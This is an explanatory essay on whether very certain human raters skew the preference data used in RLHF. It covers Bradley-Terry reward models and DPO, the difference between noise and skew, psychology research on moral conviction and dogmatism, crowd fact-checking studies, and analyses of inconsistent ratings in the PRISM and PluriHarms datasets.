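# Do very certain raters degrade the preference data used to teach AI models values?

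## How raters' judgments become a model's values

Preference data record which of an AI model's answers people preferred, or how people scored each answer. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these data to train the models to give answers that people judge better. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, whom many papers call annotators, label, score or compare texts, mostly for pay.

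Many of the judgments raters make have little to do with morality, such as which recipe is clearer or which code runs. But some prompts concern contested content, meaning material on which informed people disagree for moral or political reasons, such as abortion, immigration, or what counts as an insult to a religion. When raters choose between two answers to these prompts, they are partly choosing between values, and a model trained on thousands of such choices may learn whatever patterns they contain. Some raters hesitate over every item, while others arrive with firm views and apply them at once. Researchers disagree about whether raters with firm views push preference data in a consistent direction or supply judgments that the data ought to contain.

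### From one comparison to a trained model

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt, such as a user's question about whether a country should admit fewer immigrants. The model writes two answers, and a rater picks one. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method works in large part because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The rater only compares the two answers, so the chosen one may still be wrong or poor.

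Some projects ask raters to score each answer separately, for instance from 1 to 5. More often, Lambert writes, raters mark a scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early Anthropic project used a scale with eight steps and no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. Before training, Anthropic reduced each rating to a win or a loss, as other developers have done, which means that an overwhelming preference for A and a slight one are recorded the same way.

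The developer next trains a reward model, a second model that predicts how raters would score an answer. Lambert calls it a proxy objective: it stands in for human judgment during the rest of training. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward r. To connect these numbers with raters' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for paired comparisons:

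P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Adding 10 to both rewards does not change the probability. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice. *Reward Modeling*, an online course, derives this "logistic loss" from the same formula.

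If 60 out of 100 raters choose A, the reward difference that best fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If 80 choose A, it is about 1.39. The formula has a term for each answer but none for the rater, so the fit doesn't depend on who made a choice or how sure they were. Under this standard method, a very certain rater gets one vote per comparison, the same as a hesitant one, unless the developer weights votes by confidence. Without that weighting, certainty can affect the data only through which answers the rater picks.

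When a project averages raters' scores, people who use the ends of the scale have more influence on the result, whether or not they are certain of their judgments. For example, if four raters give an answer 50 out of 100 and a fifth gives it 100, the fifth rater alone raises the average from 50 to 60.

In the last stage, the language model answers many new prompts that no rater has seen, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Raters' choices affect this stage only through the reward model.

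Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same records of chosen and rejected answers but needs no separate reward model. It divides an answer's probability under the language model being trained by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, then uses the logarithm of that ratio, times a constant, in place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one.

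Training a model on raters' judgments assumes that each rater has a preference about the answer, that the task captures it, and that combining the judgments of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) set out these assumptions in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They accept them as a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold views that persist over time, and use an interface that does not distort those views. These conditions plausibly hold when one of two answers is clearly better, but all of them are harder to meet when the content is contested. Two raters may mean different things by "harmful", a third may never have thought about the issue, and there may be no single true signal to recover.

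### Where human ratings still enter in 2026

Written principles and AI feedback have replaced much of the comparing that raters once did. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a "constitution" describing the values it wants the model to have. During training, the model uses these principles to critique and revise its own answers, so Anthropic does not rely solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has also trained models on AI-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. It found that these texts improved alignment and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

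OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target that the company trains models towards and evaluates them against, and adds that no single method teaches all the behaviour it covers. In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

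At least one leading developer still uses raters, alongside a constitution, for a current model. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical report that came with that model in the second half of 2026, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection is the comparison of answers described above. In safety evaluation people judge whether a model behaves safely, and in adversarial testing they try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also states in the card that the constitution's values are the aim of the training that turns the raw model into an assistant.

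Human judgments can also reach a model indirectly. Lambert notes that many teams avoid the expense of collecting new human data by using AI feedback or reward models built by others. If those reward models were trained on human comparisons, the new model inherits the choices of raters its developer never met. Written principles also leave room for judgment, because a person or a model still has to decide whether a particular answer about abortion, for example, is fair to both sides. OpenAI concedes that what "helpful and safe" means depends heavily on context and on value-laden decisions.

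Outsiders cannot work out how much of a current model's values comes from raters. Lambert calls the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown. The workforce has also changed, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models. According to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. If very certain raters do distort preference data, outsiders cannot tell how much of value training the distortion now affects. Results from the years when value training relied mostly on human comparisons probably overstate its effect on a 2026 model.

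### What "certain" can mean

The phrase "a very certain rater" can describe several different kinds of people. Suppose a rater reads a model's answer in favour of lower immigration and scores how harmful it is from 0 to 100. At least five properties of this rater, or of the score, could be called certainty or confused with it.

| Property | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | How sure raters say they are of one particular label | "I'm 95% sure about the 60 I just gave" |
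| Conviction | A lasting view that someone holds as a matter of right and wrong, whatever the item | The rater believes that turning refugees away is wrong, and believed it last year |
| Extremity | How far a rating lies from the middle of the scale | A score of 97, or of 3 |
| Ideology | A broad political outlook that links views on many issues | The rater sides with the left on borders, taxes and policing alike |
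| Expertise | Knowledge or training that bears on the item | The rater practises immigration law and spots a false claim about asylum |

Confidence, extreme scores, partisanship, strong convictions and expertise don't always go together. One rater can be certain that an answer deserves exactly 50, the middle of the scale, while another gives a 97 with little confidence. People in the political centre may hold strong convictions about torture, and people who always vote for the same party may hold few convictions about anything. An immigration lawyer may know enough to be less sure about an immigration question than a layperson.

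Certainty and partisanship also overlap. If raters with strong convictions tend to be more partisan, then comparing certain raters with uncertain ones partly compares partisans with everyone else, and a difference between the groups isn't enough to show that certainty caused it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement between raters. Several of them link political attitudes to how raters judge toxic language, and one found that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. These findings concern ideology and moral outlook, and none of them shows how a rater's reported certainty affects their judgments.

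Expertise clearly helps with some questions. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had crowd workers mark factual errors in model answers, then carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowd workers underestimated the error rate and were even less likely to notice errors in assertively worded answers, though that finding concerns the tone of the answer, not the certainty of the rater. Similarly, a lawyer's training can help them determine whether a claim about asylum procedure is false, but not how many refugees a country ought to admit.

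### Noise and skew

Ratings contain two kinds of error, noise and skew. Noise differs at random between raters and comes from things like misclicks, tiredness and misread sentences. One rater's error upwards tends to offset another's downwards, so a developer can reduce noise by hiring more raters and averaging their ratings. Skew is a shift in one direction that raters share, so it remains however many ratings are averaged.

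Suppose the right score for an answer on a 100-point harm scale is 50. If 20% of raters score it 15 points too high and the rest are right on average, the mean shifts by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, to 53. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the mean, which measures how far chance alone typically moves an average, is 20 divided by the square root of the number of raters. For 100 raters, that is 20/10 = 2 points.

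| Raters | Standard error (noise) | Shift of the mean (skew) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 3 points |
| 400 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 3 points |

With 25 raters, chance hides the skew. With 10,000 the developer knows the average very precisely, and it is the wrong number.

Real projects collect far fewer ratings per item. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, originally provided only the mean score from five raters, according to Xu and colleagues. With five raters and the same scatter, the standard error is about 9 points, which is too large for anyone to detect a 3-point shift in a single item. The shift can still affect a reward model, which learns from thousands of items together, because random errors largely cancel across items but a shift that recurs on every immigration prompt does not.

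The same thing happens with comparisons. Suppose raters would split evenly between A and B, except that one in five always picks A. The other 80% divide 40 to 40, so A wins 60% of the votes, and the reward model learns a difference of about 0.41 where there should be none. Adding more raters makes that estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. Random slips have a milder effect, though here it doesn't average out completely either. If raters hit the wrong button 10% of the time, a true split of 80 to 20 becomes 74 to 26. A still wins, but the learned difference falls from 1.39 to about 1.05.

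Some of the disagreement in actual data must be noise. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. But error seems to account for a minority of the cases in which raters disagree with each other. Over 30% of the examples in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, another preference dataset, contain disagreement, and Xu and colleagues report an analysis in which fewer than 25% of those cases were pure error. The rest include differences of taste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates label noise from preference ambiguity, where no single correct preference may exist, as when one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long.

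Differences of taste don't necessarily produce skew, since they may pull scores in both directions. Measuring skew also requires a right score to compare against. The right score of 50 in the example above was an assumption, and nobody can look up the right score for contested content.

### Three positions

Some argue that very certain raters skew preference data because they lean the same way often enough to shift the result, and averaging cannot remove the shift. Others, such as Ghafouri and colleagues, think the data should capture stable opinions and see the problem in unstable answers, including those from people who have no opinion. A third group argues that raters' politics, moral values and backgrounds matter more than how certain they are. Much of the research that Xu and Jurgens survey could support this view.

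## The view that highly certain raters skew the data

The case that very certain raters skew preference data rests on four premises:

1. People with strong moral convictions treat them as facts.
2. They look for less evidence before they decide.
3. They are worse at noticing when they have decided wrongly.
4. Their errors point the same way often enough that pooling does not remove them.

Suppose a rater who believes that turning refugees away is wrong compares two answers about immigration. One argues for lower immigration with accurate figures, and the other argues for higher immigration but cites a false statistic. If the premises hold, the rater dismisses the first answer's conclusion as false, chooses the second answer without checking its statistic, and feels no doubt afterwards. If many raters do this and few do the reverse, the reward model learns to favor answers that argue for higher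 immigration, even when they cite false statistics.

Some research supports each premise, but it comes from separate groups of people who answered surveys, counted dots or checked politicians' claims. Of these tasks, only fact-checking looks much like a rater's job.

### Convictions as facts

Psychologists measure moral conviction by asking people how much their feelings about an issue reflect their core moral beliefs, usually on a five-point scale. They ask about each issue separately, since someone can hold a moral conviction about abortion but not about gun control. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, a review by Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), reports an analysis that pooled 21 issues from three studies. The stronger people's conviction about an issue, the more they saw their own position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50, where 0 is no link and 1 is a perfect one) and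 as valid across times and cultures (0.44). Both correlations are large for psychology. Another review, *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, lists several studies in which people who agreed more strongly with a moral statement also saw it as more objective, along with a few exceptions.

Someone who regards their view of same-sex marriage as a personal preference can give a high score to a well-argued answer for the other side, but someone who regards it as a fact has a reason to mark that answer down as mistaken. This is an inference, because the correlations come from surveys of people's own opinions and not from rating tasks. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) describes experiments that are a little closer to rating tasks. Participants judged everyday actions such as recycling in either moral or practical terms, and those who judged in moral terms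 answered faster and more extremely. More extreme judgments could matter to projects that average raters' scores.

People with strong convictions also tend to dislike compromise. According to Skitka and colleagues, people who moralise a political issue think less of proposed compromises on it and of politicians willing to negotiate. In economic games adapted to represent political bargaining, these people took harder positions against opponents they believed disagreed with them. Such a rater might mark down an answer that gives both sides of a dispute, even though developers often want that kind of answer.

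Highly certain raters may also pay less attention to rules. When the US Supreme Court ruled on physician-assisted suicide in 2006, people's acceptance of the decision depended more on their moral conviction about the issue than on how legitimate they had considered the Court beforehand. A developer's rating guidelines have far less authority than the Supreme Court, so raters with strong convictions could plausibly set them aside too.

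The research on majority influence is more mixed. *Moral and religious convictions* calls independence from authorities and peers the most robustly replicated effect in this line of work, but the effect can be small. In *Opposing torture*, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) recruited psychology students who opposed torturing suspected terrorists and told them they would discuss the issue with four other students. Each participant first saw fake opinions from the others on a computer, all or all but one of which supported torture. The participants then gave their own opinion on a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). Of the 163 students in the analysis, 80 per cent moved towards the majority. Their average rating moved from −2.28 before the session to −0.20, and was −0.23 when they answered again in private.

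Students with stronger convictions moved less. Each extra point of conviction on the five-point scale was associated with 0.32 points less movement, after controlling for the students' certainty, how important they found the issue and how religious their view was. But adding conviction to these other measures explained only 2% more of the variation, and a single ally in the group made a difference of 0.86 points. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* also cites an experiment in which people adopted the majority's view of moral dilemmas, although it concludes that people conform less when their values are at stake.

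Highly certain people's resistance to majorities adds little to the case against them as raters, because raters usually work alone and never see each other's choices. Averaging also works best when people err independently, so a rater who refuses to follow the crowd, if anything, improves the pooled data. The argument depends instead on this research's findings about perceived objectivity.

Conviction also differs from certainty. Aramovich and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between the two, so certainty accounts for about 22% of the variance in conviction. Skitka and colleagues warn researchers not to use certainty as a substitute for conviction, because the two sometimes relate to other attitudes and behaviour in opposite ways. A project that asks raters only how sure they are will therefore miss many people with strong convictions and flag many who have none.

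### Noticing errors and seeking evidence

It is hard to test whether dogmatic people notice their mistakes on political questions, because researchers often cannot establish who is mistaken. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, avoided this problem by using a visual task. Participants saw two squares filled with flickering dots, chose the one with more dots, and rated the probability that they were right. The researchers adjusted the difficulty for each person so that everyone got about 71% right, and they paid more to people whose confidence matched their accuracy. Participants had no political stake in the number of dots, so motivated reasoning could not explain the results.

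The main measure was metacognitive sensitivity, or how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. For example, two people might each get 71% of the answers right. One reports 90% confidence when right and 40% when wrong, while the other reports 75% every time. Their average confidence is almost the same, but only the first can tell when they have made a mistake.

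The participants also answered questionnaires about politics, which the researchers used to score "dogmatic intolerance", a combination of rigid beliefs and intolerance of opposing political views. One of the statements that counted most towards the score was "My opinions are right and will stand the test of time." In samples of 381 and 417 Americans, people with higher scores had lower metacognitive sensitivity, though they judged the dots just as well.

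In another part of the experiment, participants saw more dots after making their choice and before rating their confidence. The new dots always pointed to the correct square, so people who had chosen wrongly should have become less confident. Dogmatic people lowered their confidence less than others did. When they had chosen correctly, the new evidence raised their confidence about as much as it raised other people's. In the model that best explained the differences between people, making a choice adds confidence to the chosen option, whatever the evidence.

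Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020) used a similar task in *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* to study how people look for evidence in two samples of 370 and 364 Americans. After a first guess about the dots, participants could spend 5 or 20 points to see a clearer version before giving a final answer, which earned 100 points if correct. More dogmatic people chose to see the clearer version less often, which made their final answers less accurate. They also earned less money.

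To find out why, the researchers modelled each decision to buy with the same logistic function that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × cost)))

Here β₀ is a person's general willingness to look, and β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly confidence and cost affect the decision. For most people β₁ is negative, since they look less when they feel sure. Dogmatic people had a lower β₀ and a β₁ closer to zero, but they responded to cost like everyone else. They were therefore less likely than others to look again when unsure, but behaved much like others when confident.

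The table shows the strength of these links as standardised coefficients, where 0 means no link. A negative number means more dogmatic people did less of the thing described.

| Behaviour | Researchers | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling their own right answers from wrong ones | Rollwage and colleagues | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Losing confidence when new evidence contradicted them | Rollwage and colleagues | −0.15 | −0.10 |
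| Paying for more evidence | Schulz and colleagues | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Average confidence, dots task | Rollwage and colleagues | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Average confidence, search task | Schulz and colleagues | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

These effects are small. Pooling both samples, Schulz and colleagues found that dogmatism and information search share 1.2% of their variation. If both follow a bell curve, about 54% of the more dogmatic half search less than the median person, compared with 46% of the less dogmatic half. Dropping the more dogmatic half of a rater pool would therefore barely change how carefully its raters check facts on average.

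Rollwage and colleagues think their results set a lower bound. They argue that insight into value judgments is closer to what drives radical beliefs than insight into judgments about dots, so the link there may be stronger, and that a small bias could build up as someone meets the same issue repeatedly. That is possible, and some later work fits it. Decety and colleagues cite research in which dogmatic people, and people with poor metacognitive sensitivity, were less likely to correct false beliefs about climate change after seeing new information. They also cite a reanalysis of data from 1,191 people, in which conservatives in particular were worse at telling when they had misjudged news stories that conflicted with their ideology. These tasks are closer to a rater's work than judging dots is, but their questions had right answers, and a choice between two values may not have one.

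Both papers include a second sample that supports the first, but the same London laboratory collected it, and the two papers share three authors. The second samples relied on one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. The search result in the second sample had a one-tailed p of 0.039 and would have missed the usual 0.05 threshold on a two-tailed test, although the pooled result is much stronger (p = 0.002). Some secondary results did not replicate. In the first sample of Rollwage and colleagues, more conservative people also responded less to contrary evidence (−0.17), but in the second that link almost disappeared (−0.02). The climate research supports the main finding by extending it to another subject, but it does not repeat the same experiment.

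A bigger difficulty is that the dogmatic people were no more confident than anyone else on average, as the table shows. They were too confident when they were wrong, which a developer can detect only by knowing the right answer. Schulz and colleagues also measured "political belief superiority", or how sure people were that their policy views were better than other people's. This is closer than dogmatism to what most people mean by a rater who is very sure of their politics, and it had no reliable link with information search (0.03 and −0.07). Neither did the extremity of people's political position, for which the coefficients had opposite signs in the two samples (0.07 and −0.13). The laboratory evidence therefore counts much more against people with a rigid style of thinking than against people who are certain of their political opinions.

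### Confident fact-checkers

Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) came closest to a direct test in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*. They asked paid online workers to judge political statements and say how confident they were. Developers use judgments of this kind to train AI systems to spot misinformation.

Draws and colleagues used an existing dataset in which 200 US workers had judged 180 political statements. Of these, 120 came from PolitiFact, which mainly checks American politicians, and 60 from the fact-checking service of ABC, the Australian broadcaster. The statements came equally from the two main parties in each country and were spread evenly from false to true. Each worker rated nine of them on a five-point scale, plus two written to catch careless work. The professional fact-checkers' verdicts served as the right answers. To make the scales comparable,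 Draws and colleagues converted every judgment and verdict to −1 (false), 0 (in between) or 1 (true).

They then measured error in two ways. Signed error is the worker's judgment minus the expert's, so it is positive when the worker thinks a statement is truer than the expert does. Absolute error is the size of that difference in either direction. In the existing data, workers who reported higher average confidence had larger absolute errors (regression coefficient 0.14).

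Draws and colleagues had found this by searching through the data, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on new workers. They published their seven hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any new data. One hypothesis was that workers who are more confident in their judgments show more bias. The new study used the same statements and nearly the same task, and paid $2 a worker. Of the 2,742 people who took part, 302 completed it. Three-quarters gave up, almost all of them at the first statement, and 14% failed a quality check.

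As hypothesized, confidence again predicted absolute error, but the coefficient was 0.06 (p < 0.001), less than half the earlier figure. The simple correlation was 0.20, so confidence accounted for about 4% of the variation in error between workers. If the coefficient is in the units of the scales, as its size suggests, moving from the bottom to the top of the five-point confidence scale adds about a quarter of a point of error on a scale from 0 to 2. This effect is larger than the one in the dot experiments but still modest.

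This result also isn't evidence of skew, because absolute error has no direction. Suppose one confident worker rates every statement one step too true and another rates every statement one step too false. Both have an absolute error of 1, but their errors cancel out. To skew the data, confident workers would need larger signed errors in the same direction, which the planned analysis did not test. In an unplanned analysis, a worker's confidence did predict how far their ratings lay above or below other workers' ratings. This is closer to evidence of skew, but Draws and colleagues do not state which way the confident workers leaned.

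The clearest directional results did not involve confidence. Workers as a whole rated statements as truer than they were, a skew of 0.33 on the scale from −1 to 1, almost the same as in the earlier data (0.32). They also overrated statements by people they liked and underrated statements by people they disliked (liking had a correlation of 0.25 with signed error). Belonging to the same party as the speaker made no detectable difference in the new study.

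In the earlier data, party seemed to affect accuracy. Workers, especially Republicans, were somewhat more generous to statements that suited their own politics. Workers were also too generous overall, and suspicion of other parties offset this, so the average worker judged other parties' statements more accurately than those of their own. Independents trusted statements a little less than Democrats and Republicans did, so they were usually more accurate too. The party pattern did not reappear in the new study and may have been chance, but the reasoning doesn't depend on party. If most raters lean one way, removing a rater who leans the other way makes the data worse.

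Draws and colleagues advise people who collect labels to carefully adjust the judgments of highly confident workers, and to consider prioritizing workers with moderate politics and moderate confidence. They refer to "overly strong convictions", but they measured stated confidence and did not ask whether workers held moral convictions about the issues. In the earlier data, more conservative workers also reported more confidence, and the researchers note that confidence may partly be a proxy for politics.

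The study's result applies fairly well to preference data when two answers differ in factual accuracy, because the workers, the pay and the political content are all similar. When the answers differ in the values they express, there is no PolitiFact verdict to check the ratings against, so the study cannot show that confident raters get anything wrong.

### Do their errors point the same way?

The argument depends most on its last premise, which has the least evidence. The best support comes from seven French experiments that Decety and colleagues describe, in which 3,570 participants evaluated scientific reports on hiring discrimination in academia. The more morally committed people were to gender equality, the more convincing they found research that reported discrimination against women. They were also more likely to conclude that such discrimination existed when the evidence they saw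 contradicted it. People who shared a moral commitment therefore erred in the same direction, and their prior beliefs about discrimination did not fully explain the link.

But other people hold the opposite commitments, and their mistakes may cancel these out. Both laboratory teams found more dogmatism at the far left and the far right than in the middle, so a balanced pool would contain dogmatic raters of both kinds. In *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times*, Hatori and Bhandary (2024) asked 500 Japanese adults in March 2021 how absolutely they supported or rejected staying at home during the pandemic, and tested their knowledge of the disease. People at both extremes knew less than others. Strong supporters of restrictions tended to see a higher risk of infection (a correlation of 0.32). Strong opponents tended to see a lower risk, but this correlation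 was much weaker (−0.09). Support for restrictions was also more common than opposition, so the two groups' views of the risk may not fully cancel out.

Moral convictions may also be more personal than the argument assumes. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (Novak and Skitka, 2025) tested whether people hold moral convictions to express who they are as individuals or to express their membership of a group. In three studies of Americans and Indians, covering six issues, only the personal motive predicted conviction. People who hold convictions for personal reasons have less cause to err together, though they can still end up on the same side because most political issues have only a few sides.

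How much of the shift remains then depends on the makeup of the rater pool, which is often unbalanced. In the new study by Draws and colleagues, 53% of workers were Democrats and 27% were Republicans. In the dot experiments by Rollwage and colleagues, participants rated themselves on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 100 (very conservative), and the average was 38 in one sample and 42 in the other.

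In the earlier example, the average shifted by 3 points because 20% of raters scored an answer 15 points too high. The shift would be smaller if those were the very certain raters and they disagreed with each other. If they split two to one, roughly the ratio of Democrats to Republicans in the fact-checking study, and the minority scored the answer 15 points too low, the average would shift by 1 point. If they split evenly, it would not shift. The share of very certain raters matters just as much. If they make up only 5% of the pool and all lean the same way, the average shifts by 0.75 points.

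Whether 20% is realistic depends on what counts as very certain. In the fact-checking study, 80% of workers called themselves moderate, liberal or conservative, so at most 20% were very liberal or very conservative, and many of those may not have been dogmatic. Moral conviction is much more common. The students who opposed torture averaged 3.7 out of 5 on it. But if most raters hold convictions about an issue, their ratings largely make up the average, so they are no longer a small group distorting everyone else's.

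Very certain raters could still have influence out of proportion to their numbers. According to Skitka and colleagues, people feel obliged to act on their moral convictions, and those with stronger convictions are more likely to vote, protest and volunteer. Where raters can choose their tasks, people with strong convictions about immigration might take on more of the immigration prompts. This is a guess based on research into political behaviour rather than into raters.

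Very certain raters can weaken the preference a model learns even when they are evenly split. Suppose that 80% of the pool judges two answers on their merits and prefers A by 80 to 20, while 10% always choose A and 10% always choose B. A's share of the votes falls to 74%, as it did when raters hit the wrong button 10% of the time, so the model learns a weaker preference for A. If the certain raters instead split two to one for B, A's share falls to about 71%, and if they split two to one for A, it falls to about 77%. A developer who knows how certain the raters are still can't tell the direction or size of the shift without knowing which side they are on.

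## The view that firm opinions are the signal and unstable answers the problem

People often answer questions on which they hold no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse showed this in 1964 by comparing the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, earlier and later answers were only weakly correlated, and many people seemed to answer almost at random, as if they had no attitude to report. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

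Ghafouri and colleagues apply this finding to preference data. They cite later research suggesting that people give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Non-attitudes don't predict people's behavior or fit their answers to related questions. Even well-informed people give them on questions they have never thought about. Raters, too, may have no way to decline to answer, as on the early Anthropic scale, which had no midpoint.

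If many ratings are non-attitudes, the damage would come from raters who have never thought about an issue such as immigration and choose an answer anyway. A rater who believes that turning refugees away is wrong, by contrast, would probably give the same answer next month or under a different wording, so the answer carries information about what that rater values. Confident dissent from the majority, which also occurs when people label hate speech, would be informative too.

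The psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995 how people often construct a preference while answering, out of whatever considerations come to mind. They may pick A over B in a direct choice and then give B the higher score, and they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". These constructed preferences still contain some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater prefers A in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably train on that as a weak preference for A. They object to training on answers that depend on wording or order, because a model should not learn those effects.

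### Four kinds of answer and four tests

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, ordered by how much information they give about values, from none to a lot. The examples below are scores that one rater gave to the same answer in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings.

| Type | What it is | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
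| Constructed preference | The rater builds a preference from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the task and interpret the rating with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rating comes from a fault in the task or a misreading | An answer that only repeated the user's prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
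| Genuine preference | The rating reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled | An answer agreeing with a claim about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, and keep disagreements between raters |

To tell the types apart, the researchers rely on consistency. Someone with a real preference should answer equivalent questions in the same way, which they propose to test by:

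- showing the same item again later (temporal consistency)
- changing the wording but not the meaning (framing consistency)
- swapping the order of the two answers (order consistency)
- asking about several items that involve the same value (cross-item consistency).

The first three tests use the same formula. For a rater who sees n items twice, with scores r₁ and r₂, consistency is the share of items on which the two scores roughly agree:

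consistency = (number of items with |r₁ − r₂| ≤ τ) / n

The researchers suggest a tolerance τ of 15 points on a 100-point scale. A rater who sees 20 items twice and gives 16 of them scores within 15 points of each other has a temporal consistency of 0.8. For a choice between A and B, the two answers must match exactly. A rater who chooses at random will match about half the time, so a temporal consistency near 0.5 suggests non-attitudes. These repeat tests cannot detect a rater who understands "helpful" differently from everyone else but applies that meaning every time.

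### Conflicting scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. For the second, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the US to score 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be for an AI to answer them helpfully.

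Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to test consistency, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as conflicting if its two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs conflicted (20%), and in PluriHarms 240 of 673 did (36%).

Both figures overstate how often raters changed their minds. In PRISM, the software matched prompts but not answers, and only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs involved the same prompt and the same answer. In the other 71, a rater could reasonably have given different scores because one answer was better. An appendix reports a much higher rate of 55% in a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs. But PRISM asked people to score up to four models' answers to the same opening prompt, and if the wider pool includes those answers, many of its conflicts are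 just different scores for different answers.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs equivalent, but in each of the other four, one prompt asked for something worse. In 27% of the 392 observations on those four pairs, raters scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. Those observations make up about 106 of the 240 conflicts.

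A stricter count leaves 78 clear inconsistencies out of 673 (11.6%). In 47 of these, a rater scored two equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart, and in 31, a rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher than the worse one. In the most striking case, a rater gave 100 to one prompt asking how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits and 0 to the other.

A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and even this pair is open to dispute. Raters gave the first prompt an average of 80 and the second 65. Either the wording moved many raters in the same direction, which would be skew rather than noise, or they saw a real difference between the prompts.

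### The 44 cases behind the four types

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM conflicts to 44 in which the same person had scored the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They then assigned each case to one of the four types of inconsistency.

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artifact | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
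| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks, such as writing a story | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Only four cases involved moral or political content, and the researchers classified none of them as a non-attitude. The non-attitudes were almost all about greetings and facts. Converse found people without opinions on political issues, but these cases don't show that raters lack opinions on contested content.

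The link between content and type also comes partly from the coding rules. The researchers leaned towards "non-attitude" if nobody could plausibly hold a preference about the content, as with a greeting, and towards "constructed preference" if people could evaluate an answer in several legitimate ways. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is interpretive and that an extreme non-attitude can look the same as a very unstable constructed preference. Because they examined only conflicting scores, they also can't say how common either type is.

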